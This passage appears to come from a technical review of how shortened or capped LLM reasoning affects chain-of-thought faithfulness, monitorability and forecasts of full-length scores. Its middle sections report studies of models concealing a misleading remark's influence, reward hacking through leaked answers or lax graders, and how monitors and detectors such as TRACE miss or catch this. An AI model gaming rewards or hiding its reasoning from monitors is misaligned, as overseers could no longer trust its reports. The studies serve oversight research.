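| L1 | A correct answer close to a length stated in the prompt | Those longer than the stated length |
| Group length penalty | A correct answer, with a bonus for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem | Any that is longer than the other attempts |

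They applied all three to Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, and tested the L1 models with stated lengths of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens. This made 15 combinations of model and setting in total.

To measure faithfulness, they asked whether the reasoning helps someone predict what the model will do next. A predictor, which is another language model, gets a question and the reasoning model's answer to it. It then guesses how the reasoning model will answer a similar question, such as whether a patient with slightly different test results has diabetes. The predictor does this with and without the chain of thought for the original question. If its accuracy is $a_{\text{no}}$ without the reasoning and $a_{\text{cot}}$ with it, the score is

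$$\text{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the improvement in accuracy as a percentage of the largest possible improvement. For Olmo before the extra training, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 77.9 percent, an NSG of 38.4 percent. The table gives NSG across seven datasets, six about predicting facts such as a person's income or illness and one about moral choices for self-driving cars.

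| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 29.8% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.0% | 29.6% | 38.5% |
| Group length penalty | 23.0% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 24.6% | 30.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 24.3% | 26.4% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell clearly in 11 of the 15 combinations, but reasoning length explains little of the decline. The group length penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65 percent and raised its faithfulness score. With L1, the same model scored lower with 3,000 tokens than with 512.

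Most of the loss in score came from inconsistent answers. When a model answers yes to the same question six times in ten, its answer is hard to predict however good its explanation is. Changes in the score had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency and 0.46 with changes in length. In 8 of the 11 combinations with a clear loss, the drop in consistency accounted for more than half of the loss.

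The diabetes task is an extreme example. Before training, Olmo named a patient's glucose level as the main factor in its answers and relied on it almost without exception. After L1 training with a stated length of 1,000 tokens, it still named glucose as the main factor but no longer followed it reliably, and its score fell from 76.7 to 11.8 percent. Scores rose on some other tasks. Qwen3-8B became more consistent in predicting whether breast cancer would return, and its score rose by 10 to 19 points, depending on the setting.

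Whether this counts as a loss of faithfulness depends partly on the definition, because the reasoning was often as informative as before but the model had become erratic. The effect is the same for a person relying on the explanation. The reasoning itself also became less informative in a separate, smaller way. When a change in the question altered a model's answer, the trained models' reasoning was often a worse guide to that change than the original models' reasoning.

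### What a monitor still catches after training

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured monitorability with OpenAI's intervention method. In one test, the model helps a user with a decision after learning about the user's views, either from a short profile or indirectly from emails or browsing history. The monitor has to spot when the model adjusts its answer to suit those views. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, even when its reasoning was up to 70 percent shorter. Even the shortest chains of thought usually began by summarising the user's views and relating them to the answer, which takes only a sentence or two.

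The other test used 150 medical questions with a misleading remark added, for example that most of the user's colleagues favour a wrong answer. Scores fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models. But with L1 and a stated length of 512 tokens, scores fell by more than 0.2 on all three models, and Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The models obscured the remark's influence in different ways. When shortened this much, Qwen3-8B's reasoning often omitted the remark. The monitor classified the remark as ignored in 40 percent of the answers that matched it, compared with 6 percent before training. Qwen3-4B's reasoning more often mentioned the remark but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument, so the remark no longer looked like the reason for the answer. The share of such cases rose from 11 to 37 percent.

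Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss depended more on how much shorter the reasoning had become compared with the same model before training than on its absolute length. Olmo under the 512-token setting wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. A single minimum token count for safe monitoring therefore wouldn't work across models.

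The L1 results on Qwen3-4B also support the length effect in OpenAI's tests. The three settings use the same weights and differ only in the length stated in the prompt, and monitorability on the medical questions increased with that length. On the test of users' views, even the shortest setting was long enough for the model to reveal the influence, so the effect of length depends on how much the model has to write to do so.

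Training for brevity can also strengthen a misleading remark's influence on the model's answer. Before training, a remark naming a wrong answer as what doctors most often diagnose raised the chance that Olmo picked that answer by 25 percentage points. After training with the group length penalty, the remark raised that chance by 39 points. The monitor might still catch a similar share of these cases, but there would be more of them.

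Lewis-Lim and colleagues also discuss two earlier studies with conflicting results. Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that penalising a model for its word count had no consistent effect on monitorability, although some models learned to reason about reward hacking in Chinese. Max Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and found that it fell in toy tasks when they penalised reasoning above a fixed length. Each study tried only one kind of penalty. In the newer results, mild shortening did little harm and severe shortening did more, which may explain the conflict, but nobody has yet compared the penalties on the same tasks.

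*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, however, found that raising the maximum length of answers in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens reduced monitorability, most clearly in mathematics and code, while slightly improving performance. The paper suggests that the higher limit encouraged rambling or repetitive reasoning. So a higher training cap won't automatically make reasoning easier to monitor. This doesn't contradict the effort results, which compare one model with itself at different effort settings.

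Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't include long agent tasks, where monitoring matters most, in their experiments. They considered a test in which agents pursue a hidden harmful goal alongside ordinary work, but even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete its tasks reliably enough to measure.

### Cutting the reasoning to see when the answer settles

Some researchers cut a model's reasoning short to test whether the answer depends on it. If the model gives the same answer after a tenth of its reasoning as after all of it, the rest may be a justification for an answer it had already reached.

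Lanham, Chen and colleagues used this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), before the current kind of reasoning model existed. They asked a 175-billion-parameter model to think step by step on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut off its reasoning after each sentence and asked for an answer. Reasoning changed the final answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions and more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems.

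Reasoning could change the model's answers without making them much more accurate. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only 1 point, but cutting it affected answers more than on any other set except algebra. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same number of tokens to compute with but no useful text. This didn't raise accuracy, so extra computation alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning.

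The paper notes that reasoning written after a model settles on its answer can still describe the real reasons for it, and that reasoning that affects the answer can still omit some of them. The chains of thought averaged only four sentences, so the percentages are weak evidence about models that write thousands of tokens.

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five reasoning models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. They let each model finish, divided its chain of thought into tenths by token count, and forced an answer after each tenth. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy was 31 to 42 percent with no reasoning and 49 to 73 percent with all of it. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40 percent of the chain, and the models' preference for their eventual answer also grew, so much of the reasoning affected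 the answers.

To test whether its content mattered, the partial reasoning was replaced with other text of the same length, and the results were compared with those from giving no reasoning at all.

| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own full reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
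| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

These curves show how answers develop over a complete chain, with position measured as a percentage of the chain's length. The first fifth of a chain might be 400 tokens on one question and 4,000 on another, and nobody can find the one-fifth point until the model has finished. A developer therefore can't use the curves to predict accuracy under a fixed limit of, for example, 2,000 tokens.

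### Finding hidden reward hacking

If a model has found a shortcut, such as an answer leaked in the prompt, it may be able to give the rewarded answer long before its written reasoning gets there. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this into a test called TRACE. It cuts a chain of thought at several percentages of its length, forces answers at each point and records the average reward they earn. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Two invented chains show the difference:

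| Share of the chain kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Using a leaked answer | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.95 |

Both chains end with full reward, and their text may look equally sensible. TRACE flags a chain if its area is larger than the average for the model before reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues assume that this earlier model doesn't cheat.

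The researchers tested the method by training small Qwen2.5 models in environments with deliberate flaws. In one mathematics environment, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the marking program accepted any negative number, and models learned to solve the problem normally and put a minus sign in front of the answer. To confirm that a model was copying the disguised answer, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed.

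For a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while a monitor reading the reasoning levelled off near 0.7. F1 combines the share of hacks a method catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and its maximum is 1. In coding, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. Reasoning length didn't reveal the cheating. One small model learned to write no reasoning under a flawed coding reward, so neither method had anything to examine.

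TRACE has several weaknesses. A model that solves an easy problem quickly and then keeps checking its work gets a higher score even if it isn't cheating, because it settles on its answer early. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem, because a model can often guess the answer without reasoning. If the starting model already cheats, the threshold is too high. Wang and colleagues expect that training a model to lower its TRACE score would teach it to hide the shortcut until the end of its reasoning.

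A length cap changes the score too. Suppose an honest model reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens and spends another 7,000 checking it. Its answer settles 30 percent of the way through the chain, giving an area of about 0.7. If a cap stops the chain at 4,000 tokens and the experimenter treats those tokens as the whole chain, the answer settles 75 percent of the way through and the area is about 0.25. A threshold set on capped runs would therefore be wrong for full-length runs, even if the model behaved identically in both.

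*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up method that needs no marking program. It measures how strongly a model favours particular answers at each step, whether or not those answers would earn a reward. With disguised answers in mathematics, this method and TRACE both had an F1 of 0.90 on a small Qwen2.5 model, compared with 0.62 for a monitor reading the text. The new method took 0.35 seconds per response, while TRACE took 3.8. Both methods had a smaller lead over the monitor when the prompt openly attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, with an F1 of 0.73 for the new method, 0.66 for TRACE and 0.64 for the monitor.

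Both studies compared their methods with fairly old monitors, Qwen2.5 models in one and GPT-4o in the other. A stronger monitor might narrow the gap, but it couldn't find a shortcut that leaves no trace in the text.

### Had the model already decided?

A forced answer may be one the model had already reached, or it may be a guess that the interruption produced. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) notes that the model can still combine information from the earlier text as it processes the request for an answer. It may therefore work out something new at that point.

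The format of the request can also distort the result. In the study by Ballon and colleagues, Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped sharply between 90 and 100 percent of its reasoning. The drop came from formatting rather than a late change in the model's answer. In 27 percent of its chains, the model had used a mathematical command that draws a box around an answer, which made it more likely to pick option A when the researchers asked for a single letter.

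Their experiment with pairs of models is better evidence that a forced answer can differ from the one a model would reach by continuing to reason. They took part of the reasoning that had led one model to a wrong answer and gave it to a second, usually stronger, model. On GPQA Diamond, when given the first fifth of the reasoning, the second model was right 21 to 34 percent of the time if it had to answer at once and 43 to 68 percent if it could continue reasoning first. The text was the same in both cases, so a wrong immediate answer often didn't mean that the model would have kept that answer had it continued. The difference may be smaller when a model continues its own reasoning instead of another model's.

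Other evidence suggests that forced answers do reflect something present before the interruption. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) used forced answers to find the point at which a model's answer stops changing, then trained a classifier to recognise that point from the model's activations alone. The classifier worked across several model families and on kinds of data it hadn't been trained on. Since it works without interrupting the model, the activations must already contain information about whether the answer has settled. But its training labels came from forced answers, so it can't independently confirm that those answers identify the right moment.

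Agreement between a forced answer and the final one is also weaker evidence than it looks. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that a forecasting model's immediate answer matched its usual reasoned answer on 67 percent of test questions. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 points on familiar kinds of question, so most of the changes it made either offset each other or replaced one wrong forecast with another. When the answers matched, the model may have decided at once and then justified its choice, or it may have considered the alternatives and returned to its first answer.

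An experimenter can partly separate these possibilities by letting the model continue many times from the same cut. If 98 of 100 continuations end with the forced answer, the rest of the reasoning rarely changes the answer. If only 60 do, the forced answer was a leading candidate, but further reasoning could still have changed it. Even 98 matches wouldn't show why the model chose that answer. A model that has seen a leaked answer may be able to repeat it when interrupted and still solve the problem properly when left alone. Wang and colleagues' check with a wrong leaked answer is therefore needed to establish that the model was copying.

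## Predicting full-length results from cheap runs

Much of the evidence on capped reasoning comes from researchers who had enough compute to run a model both with and without the cap. Researchers who don't have enough for both have to estimate the full-length result from runs that use less compute. The accuracy of that estimate depends largely on whether the cap only cuts the reasoning off or also changes how the model reasons.

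### Replaying finished runs under a lower limit

Experimenters who store long runs can work out what each run would have scored under any lower limit, as AISI did for its capability curves. For single answers, replaying a silent cutoff takes no further computation, but forcing an answer takes one short extra generation at each cut.

Replay only works from long runs to short ones, but it can still reduce the compute that later experiments need. A researcher who wants to compare fifty prompts can run one of them at full length, find the lowest cap that leaves its score almost unchanged, and use that cap for the other forty-nine. Some of those prompts may make the model reason for longer, so the researcher still has to record how many answers hit the cap for each prompt.

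In *Beyond Success Rate*, the July 2026 study of security agents, the agents attempted 39 hacking challenges three times each, usually with up to $2.10 to spend. The study then replayed those runs under a limit of $0.80 per attempt.

| Model | Success replayed at $0.80 | Success in the full run | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 10.3 |
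| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9% | 43.9% | 0.0 |

Each full run is compared with its own earlier stages, so chance differences between separate runs can't produce these gains. The zero for DeepSeek v4 Pro is uninformative because the researchers limited that model to $0.75 from the start. Its runs ended before the replay limit, so there was nothing left to replay.

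The researchers also reran the agent on a set of defensive tasks with a spending limit raised in advance. When they doubled DeepSeek v4 Flash's allowance from $2.10 to $4.20, its score went from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the change was −4.9 to +6.9 points, so there could still be a real gain of several points. The agent was also limited to 250 messages, which it reached in 8 of 93 attempts with the smaller allowance and 14 of 93 with the larger one. This is weak evidence that more room wouldn't help, because the message limit partly replaced the spending limit as the constraint.

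### Agents that know their budget

The agents in that study weren't told their budget, so a limit set in advance should give the same result as a replayed one, apart from chance. An agent told that its budget is small may work differently, for example by trying the most likely fix first instead of surveying the files at length.

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised this problem in a discussion of METR's data on cost and time horizons. The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that the curves for several OpenAI models cross, so a newer model could be cheaper than an older one for tasks of some lengths and more expensive for others. In a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt (2026) replied that these curves show how an agent performs when someone cuts it off early, which is probably well below the best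 it could do for that money. An agent that leaves part of the task until its budget has nearly run out will look very weak at low cost, and he gave GPT-5 as an example. Ord agreed. Some of the crossings may therefore come from how the models spread their work over the budget rather than from what they can do at low cost.

An experiment on web search agents gives an idea of how large this effect is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, limited how many times Gemini 2.5 Pro could use each of its two tools, a search engine and a page reader. In some runs, a tracker showed the agent how many calls it had left after each one. The table gives accuracy on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online.

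| Calls allowed per tool | Agent without the tracker | Agent with the tracker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.6% |

With 10 calls and the tracker, the agent did as well as it did with 100 calls and no tracker. Replaying the long runs of the agent without the tracker would have understated what the agent could score with 10 calls by about 2.5 points, or a fifth. The gain from the larger limit is similar in both columns (2.3 and 1.8 points), so in this case replay would misjudge the score itself more than the gain. The margins of error are around 1 point, so the comparison of gains is rough.

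The agent that wasn't told its search limit also made only about 14 searches per question out of an allowed 100. It often stopped because it had concluded that it had an answer or was stuck. Raising a limit that an agent rarely reaches changes little, so a flat curve here doesn't show that more searching would be useless.

Telling an agent its budget also has a drawback, because the score then depends partly on how well the agent manages that budget. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate, as they worked, how much more budget they would need to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks they were unlikely to complete. More capable agents were only slightly better at this, with a correlation of about 0.35. Replay therefore better predicts what happens when a user stops an agent without warning, while telling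 the agent its budget is closer to how a careful customer would use it.

### Extending a success curve to longer reasoning

Replay can't show what would happen beyond the longest run. To estimate that, researchers fit a formula to short runs and extend it. The simplest is the formula for repeated independent tries, with each block of tokens as one try. If $q$ is the chance of solving a problem within one block, the chance of solving it within $K$ blocks is

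$$s(K) = 1 - (1-q)^K$$

This ignores work in progress. Suppose two models each have a 20 percent chance of proving a theorem in one block, so one-block runs can't distinguish them. The first finds the right idea in 20 percent of blocks and always completes the proof in the same block. The second finds the idea in 50 percent of blocks. Once it has the idea, it has a 40 percent chance of completing the proof in the same block and a 90 percent chance of completing it by the end of the next. With two blocks, the first model succeeds 36 percent of the time, as the formula predicts. The second succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.55$.

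Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, measure the two steps separately. They call finding the idea discovery and completing the proof execution, and combine them as

$$s(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k)\,\varepsilon(K-k+1)$$

where $p(k)$ is the probability that the model first finds a workable idea in block $k$, and $\varepsilon(\ell)$ is the probability that it completes the proof within $\ell$ blocks, counting the one in which it found the idea. To estimate $\varepsilon$, they gave the model a hint of at most 25 words containing the main idea and recorded when it produced a valid proof.

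They tested this on 57 olympiad problems with three attempts at each, or 171 attempts per model. Each block was 200,000 output tokens, and they predicted success in sessions of up to 1.6 million tokens. The model repeatedly criticised and revised its proof in these sessions, so the sessions resemble agent runs more than a single chain of thought.

The simple formula worked well for GPT-5.5, which completed 162 of 171 hinted attempts within one block and so had little unfinished work to carry over. The formula's typical error was 2.4 solved attempts out of 171, slightly better than the two-step method's 3.7. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 113 hinted attempts within one block and 153 within eight. For that model, the simple formula was typically off by 7.2 attempts and the two-step method by 2.9.

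The improvement for Opus required hinted sessions that could be as long as the ones they helped to predict. Hasan and colleagues also tried a version that needed less compute. They learned from 38 problems how execution typically improves, then used only short runs on the other 19. When they predicted sessions of 800,000 tokens this way, the error for Opus was 5.0 attempts, compared with 6.2 for a version of the simple formula and 3.4 with hinted sessions on the same problems. For GPT-5.5, the simple formula again did better. Short runs alone therefore gave a usable forecast for some models, but the researchers couldn't tell from those runs which models they were.

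Extrapolation also fails when capped runs score close to zero, because they show no trend to extend. In the budget internalization study, for example, the untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored close to zero on AIME with 4,000 tokens. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Hinted Scaling Laws* when predicting large models' scores from those of small ones. They added part of a worked solution to the prompt so that even small models solved some problems. They then fitted one curve to model size and amount of help, and used it to predict scores without help. Across several model families, the median error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3. Hints might also make tightly capped runs useful for prediction, since a model given part of the solution has less left to write, but these experiments varied model size, not reasoning length.

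### Forecasting a long training run

Training runs are where forecasts could save the most money, and the largest test of them is ScaleRL, a training recipe from Meta and several universities. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one processor. They describe progress with an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

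$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of correct answers after $C$ GPU-hours of training, and $R_0$ is the share at the start. $A$ is the ceiling the share approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the number of GPU-hours at which the run has made half its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the share rises around that point.

In the main test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters and regularly evaluated it on 1,000 problems held out from the training data, sampling 16 answers to each. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the unstable first 1,500, and then continued training to 100,000. The later measurements fell close to the predicted curve. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted progress up to 45,000.

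The prediction depended heavily on the choice of formula. The sigmoid predicted that the 8-billion-parameter model would eventually reach 64.5 percent, and the run levelled off near 65. A power law, the usual choice for the earlier stages of training, predicted 100 percent from the same data. To estimate the error in the fitted ceiling, the researchers repeated a shorter run three times. The ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

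These forecasts extended to about two or three times the training they were based on, so they are much weaker evidence that a run can predict one ten times as long. They were also for new problems from the training collection, and results on other data may be less regular. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted similar curves to models trained mainly on mathematics and found that the reliability of the forecasts depended on the mix of training problems and the subject of the test.

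In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods could predict the rest of a training run from its first 20 percent, which is a harder task. They scored forecasts on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than repeating the last measurement. The best curve-fitting method scored 0.62 on the smooth error curves of ordinary training but 0.13 on the rewards from reinforcement learning. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. The ScaleRL fits had the advantage of a stable recipe, data from at least a third of the run, and 16,000 answers per measurement.

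### When a short pilot picks the wrong cap

Khatri and colleagues also compared two training caps. With about 14,000 tokens per attempt, up to 12,000 of them for reasoning, the fitted curve made half its gain by 2,542 GPU-hours and had a ceiling of 61.0 percent. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, the curve took 11,272 GPU-hours to make half its gain, but its ceiling was 64.5 percent. The two curves were almost equally steep. Performance improved more slowly at first with the higher cap but ended higher, both on the held-back problems and on other tests. The 3.5-point difference in ceilings is slightly larger than the 2-point margin.

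ScaleRL forces an answer from attempts that reason for too long, so they can still earn a reward, whereas most runs in the budget internalization study gave such attempts no reward. Even with ScaleRL's more lenient cap, the fit to the 14,000-token run predicted results only for that cap. Establishing that a 32,000-token cap had a higher ceiling required a run at that length.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a developer. Both settings start at 30 percent and have a steepness of 2. The short cap has a ceiling of 60 percent and a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours, and the long cap has a ceiling of 66 percent and a midpoint of 8,000.

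| GPU-hours | Short cap | Long cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 45.0% | 32.1% |
| 4,000 | 54.0% | 37.2% |
| 8,000 | 58.2% | 48.0% |
| 16,000 | 59.5% | 58.8% |
| 32,000 | 59.9% | 63.9% |

A developer who stops a pilot at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose the short cap, which leads by 17 points. The short cap still leads by 10 points at 8,000 GPU-hours, but the curves cross at about 17,000, and by 32,000 the long cap leads by 4 points.

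Fitting curves to the pilot, instead of just comparing the scores, doesn't necessarily help. Well before the midpoint, the sigmoid is close to

$$R_C \approx R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{C_{\text{mid}}^{\,B}}\,C^B$$

so the data mostly determine the fraction in front of $C^B$ and say little about the ceiling and the midpoint separately. A curve with a ceiling of only 48 percent and a midpoint of 5,657 GPU-hours has the same fraction as the long cap's curve. It gives 32.0 percent at 2,000 GPU-hours and 36.0 percent at 4,000, within about a point of the true values. At 32,000, it gives 47.5 percent instead of 63.9. The developer could therefore fit the pilot almost perfectly and still conclude that the long cap was much worse.

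*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports this problem. Most of its runs covered only the early part of the curve, so the researchers gave up estimating ceilings and described only the local rate of improvement. A pilot comparing two caps has to continue until the slower setting has clearly started to level off.

Knowledge from outside the pilot may also help. Zhao and colleagues trained sets of models that differed by a code change that took effect only after the first 20 percent of the run. Choosing the run that was ahead at that point picked the better one in 46 percent of 36 pairs. Two language models that also read a description of the change ranked all 36 pairs correctly. A developer who knows from earlier work that longer caps tend to start slowly can likewise discount a shorter cap's early lead.

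### Correcting capped scores with a few full-length runs

If the experimenter can afford some full-length runs, there is no need to guess the shape of a curve. The experimenter runs many questions under the cap, runs a small random sample of further questions both ways, and adds the average difference in the sample to the capped score. This is a use of prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 for combining a few expensive measurements with many cheap ones. Adapted from the formula in Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, the estimate is

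$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \tilde c_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - c_i)$$

where $\tilde c_j$ is 1 if the model answers question $j$ correctly under the cap and 0 if not, and $c_i$ and $f_i$ are the capped and full-length results on the questions it answers both ways.

The correction works regardless of why the cap changes the score, so it also covers a limit stated in the prompt, a lower effort setting or a forced answer. Bounds based on the truncation rate work only if the cap leaves finished answers unchanged. The correction may not save any compute if the cap changes too many answers.

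Suppose 1,000 capped runs score 45 percent, and the experimenter runs 100 further questions both ways. On 32 of them the answer is wrong under the cap and right at full length, and on 2 it is the reverse. The average difference is 30 points, so the estimate is 75 percent. The differences are +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of $0.34 - 0.30^2 = 0.25$, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{1000} + \frac{0.25}{100}} \approx 0.052$$

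or 5.2 points. But if the experimenter had ignored the capped runs and used only the 100 full-length results, which also average about 75 percent, the standard error would have been $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/100}$, or 4.3 points. The 1,000 capped runs have made the estimate worse.

If instead 8 answers improve and none get worse, the estimate is 53 percent. The variance of the differences is $0.08 - 0.08^2 = 0.074$, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 5.0 for the full-length runs alone. The correction is precise here because the capped and full-length results are usually the same.

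A refinement called PPI++ prevents the loss in the first case by giving the capped results less weight. It multiplies every capped result in the formula by a number $\lambda$, which the experimenter chooses to make the standard error as small as possible:

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(f, c)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(c)}$$

The covariance measures how closely the two results vary together. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the capped runs, and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the original formula. If the capped score on the 100 paired questions is also 45 percent, as assumed in the table, the weighting does not change the estimates.

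| | 32 improve, 2 worsen | 8 improve, none worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated full-length score | 75% | 53% |
| Standard error, 100 full-length runs alone | 4.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Standard error, plain correction | 5.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Best weight $\lambda$ | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Standard error, weighted correction | 4.0 points | 2.9 points |

Even with the best weight, the 1,000 capped runs in the first case improve precision only as much as about 20 more full-length runs would, so they are worth doing only if a full-length run uses more than about 50 times as much compute as a capped one. In the second case they are equivalent to about 194 more full-length runs, which lowers the threshold to about five times as much compute.

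Cowen-Breen and colleagues used shortened reasoning to estimate what share of a set of mathematical solutions were correct. They had 250 labelled solutions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of others, and they recorded the model's judgment after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Later judgments agreed better with the labels on individual solutions, but their average was not generally a less biased estimate of the share correct. Correcting the average with the labelled solutions removed the bias. Their method can also combine judgments from several lengths. It relied mainly on the shortest when the budget was small and added longer ones as the budget grew. An experimenter could similarly combine many runs at 2,000 tokens with fewer at 8,000 and a handful at full length.

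Under a silent cutoff, an experimenter who has stored the unfinished chains can estimate full-length accuracy even more precisely by continuing a random sample of them, because only those chains can change the score. Suppose 45 percent of 1,000 capped answers are finished and right, 15 percent are finished and wrong, and 40 percent are unfinished. If the model continues 40 of the 400 unfinished chains and 30 reach the right answer, the full-length estimate is $0.45 + 0.40 \times 0.75$, or 75 percent, with a standard error of about 2.9 points. A random sample of 100 new questions would have contained about the same number of long answers, so it would have taken at least as much compute, and its standard error in the first example was at best 4.0 points. But continuing chains requires access to the model's reasoning and a way to resume it, which commercial services often don't provide.

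With either method, the experimenter should decide how to choose which questions to run at full length before seeing any full-length results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of prediction-powered inference assume a fixed sampling plan. An experimenter who keeps adding full-length runs wherever the early results look surprising needs a version designed for adaptive sampling.

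A small paired sample is also a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a model cheats in 1 percent of full-length runs and never under the cap. There is a 37 percent chance that 100 paired runs contain no cheating. The experimenter would then estimate the rate of cheating as zero with a standard error of zero, even though the sample was too small to rule cheating out.

### What to report

If researchers publish a few extra figures, readers can judge how far a capped result is likely to carry over to full-length runs. The most useful figure is the truncation rate for each model on each test, because an average over several models can hide one that failed to finish half its answers. Researchers should also say whether the model knew about the limit and how they scored unfinished answers, because the bound on the full-length score depends on both.

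The truncation rate changes as a model learns, so a single measurement isn't enough for a training run. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually became unstable when 10 to 15 percent of attempts hit the cap, and performance then fell and did not recover by itself. In their stable 8-billion-parameter runs, the rate stayed below 5 percent for more than 90 percent of training. They recommend watching the rate closely as a warning sign.

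The distribution of answer lengths helps a reader guess what a higher cap would do. Suppose 20 percent of answers hit a cap of 8,000 tokens. If another 15 percent finished between 6,000 and 8,000 tokens, many of the unfinished answers would probably have ended soon after the cap. If only 1 percent finished in that range, the unfinished answers are probably much longer or stuck in loops, and raising the cap to 10,000 would change little. The average length can't distinguish these cases, because it counts every unfinished answer as 8,000 tokens.

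Results at several caps show whether the score is still rising. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two older 32-billion-parameter models at caps from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. On AIME problems, accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell slightly. A study with a single cap of 4,000 or 16,000 tokens would have missed that peak. The capping method also matters, because a silent cutoff applied to stored chains can never make accuracy fall as the cap rises.

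The final check is to raise the cap and see whether the result changes. *Agent in a Bottle* did this for agents that had to turn their own abilities into cheap, reusable programs. The researchers reran the attempts that had exhausted their budget, without stopping them, and replaced the old results. Some agents improved substantially. But 47 of the 60 programs still performed clearly worse than the language model alone, down from 48, so the budget explained little of the overall shortfall.

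Rerunning only the attempts that hit the limit tends to exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget. Suppose half of all runs hit the cap, those that finish are right 80 percent of the time, and the rest would be right 20 percent of the time if allowed to finish. The true full-length score is 50 percent. But the reruns start from scratch and may be short, so they also average 50 percent, and the combined score is 65 percent. Resuming the stopped runs or rerunning every attempt avoids this bias. In *Agent in a Bottle*, the bias would have favoured the larger budget, which makes the small overall change more convincing.

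How far to raise the cap depends on the truncation rate. Doubling the cap is enough if almost every answer then finishes, which was not the case for the untrained models in the budget internalization study. If the prompt states the limit, some answers will change by chance, so the experimenter also needs two runs at the same cap for comparison. The sample must be large enough too, because even if 100 questions give the same results under both caps, up to about 3 percent of answers could still change on the full test.
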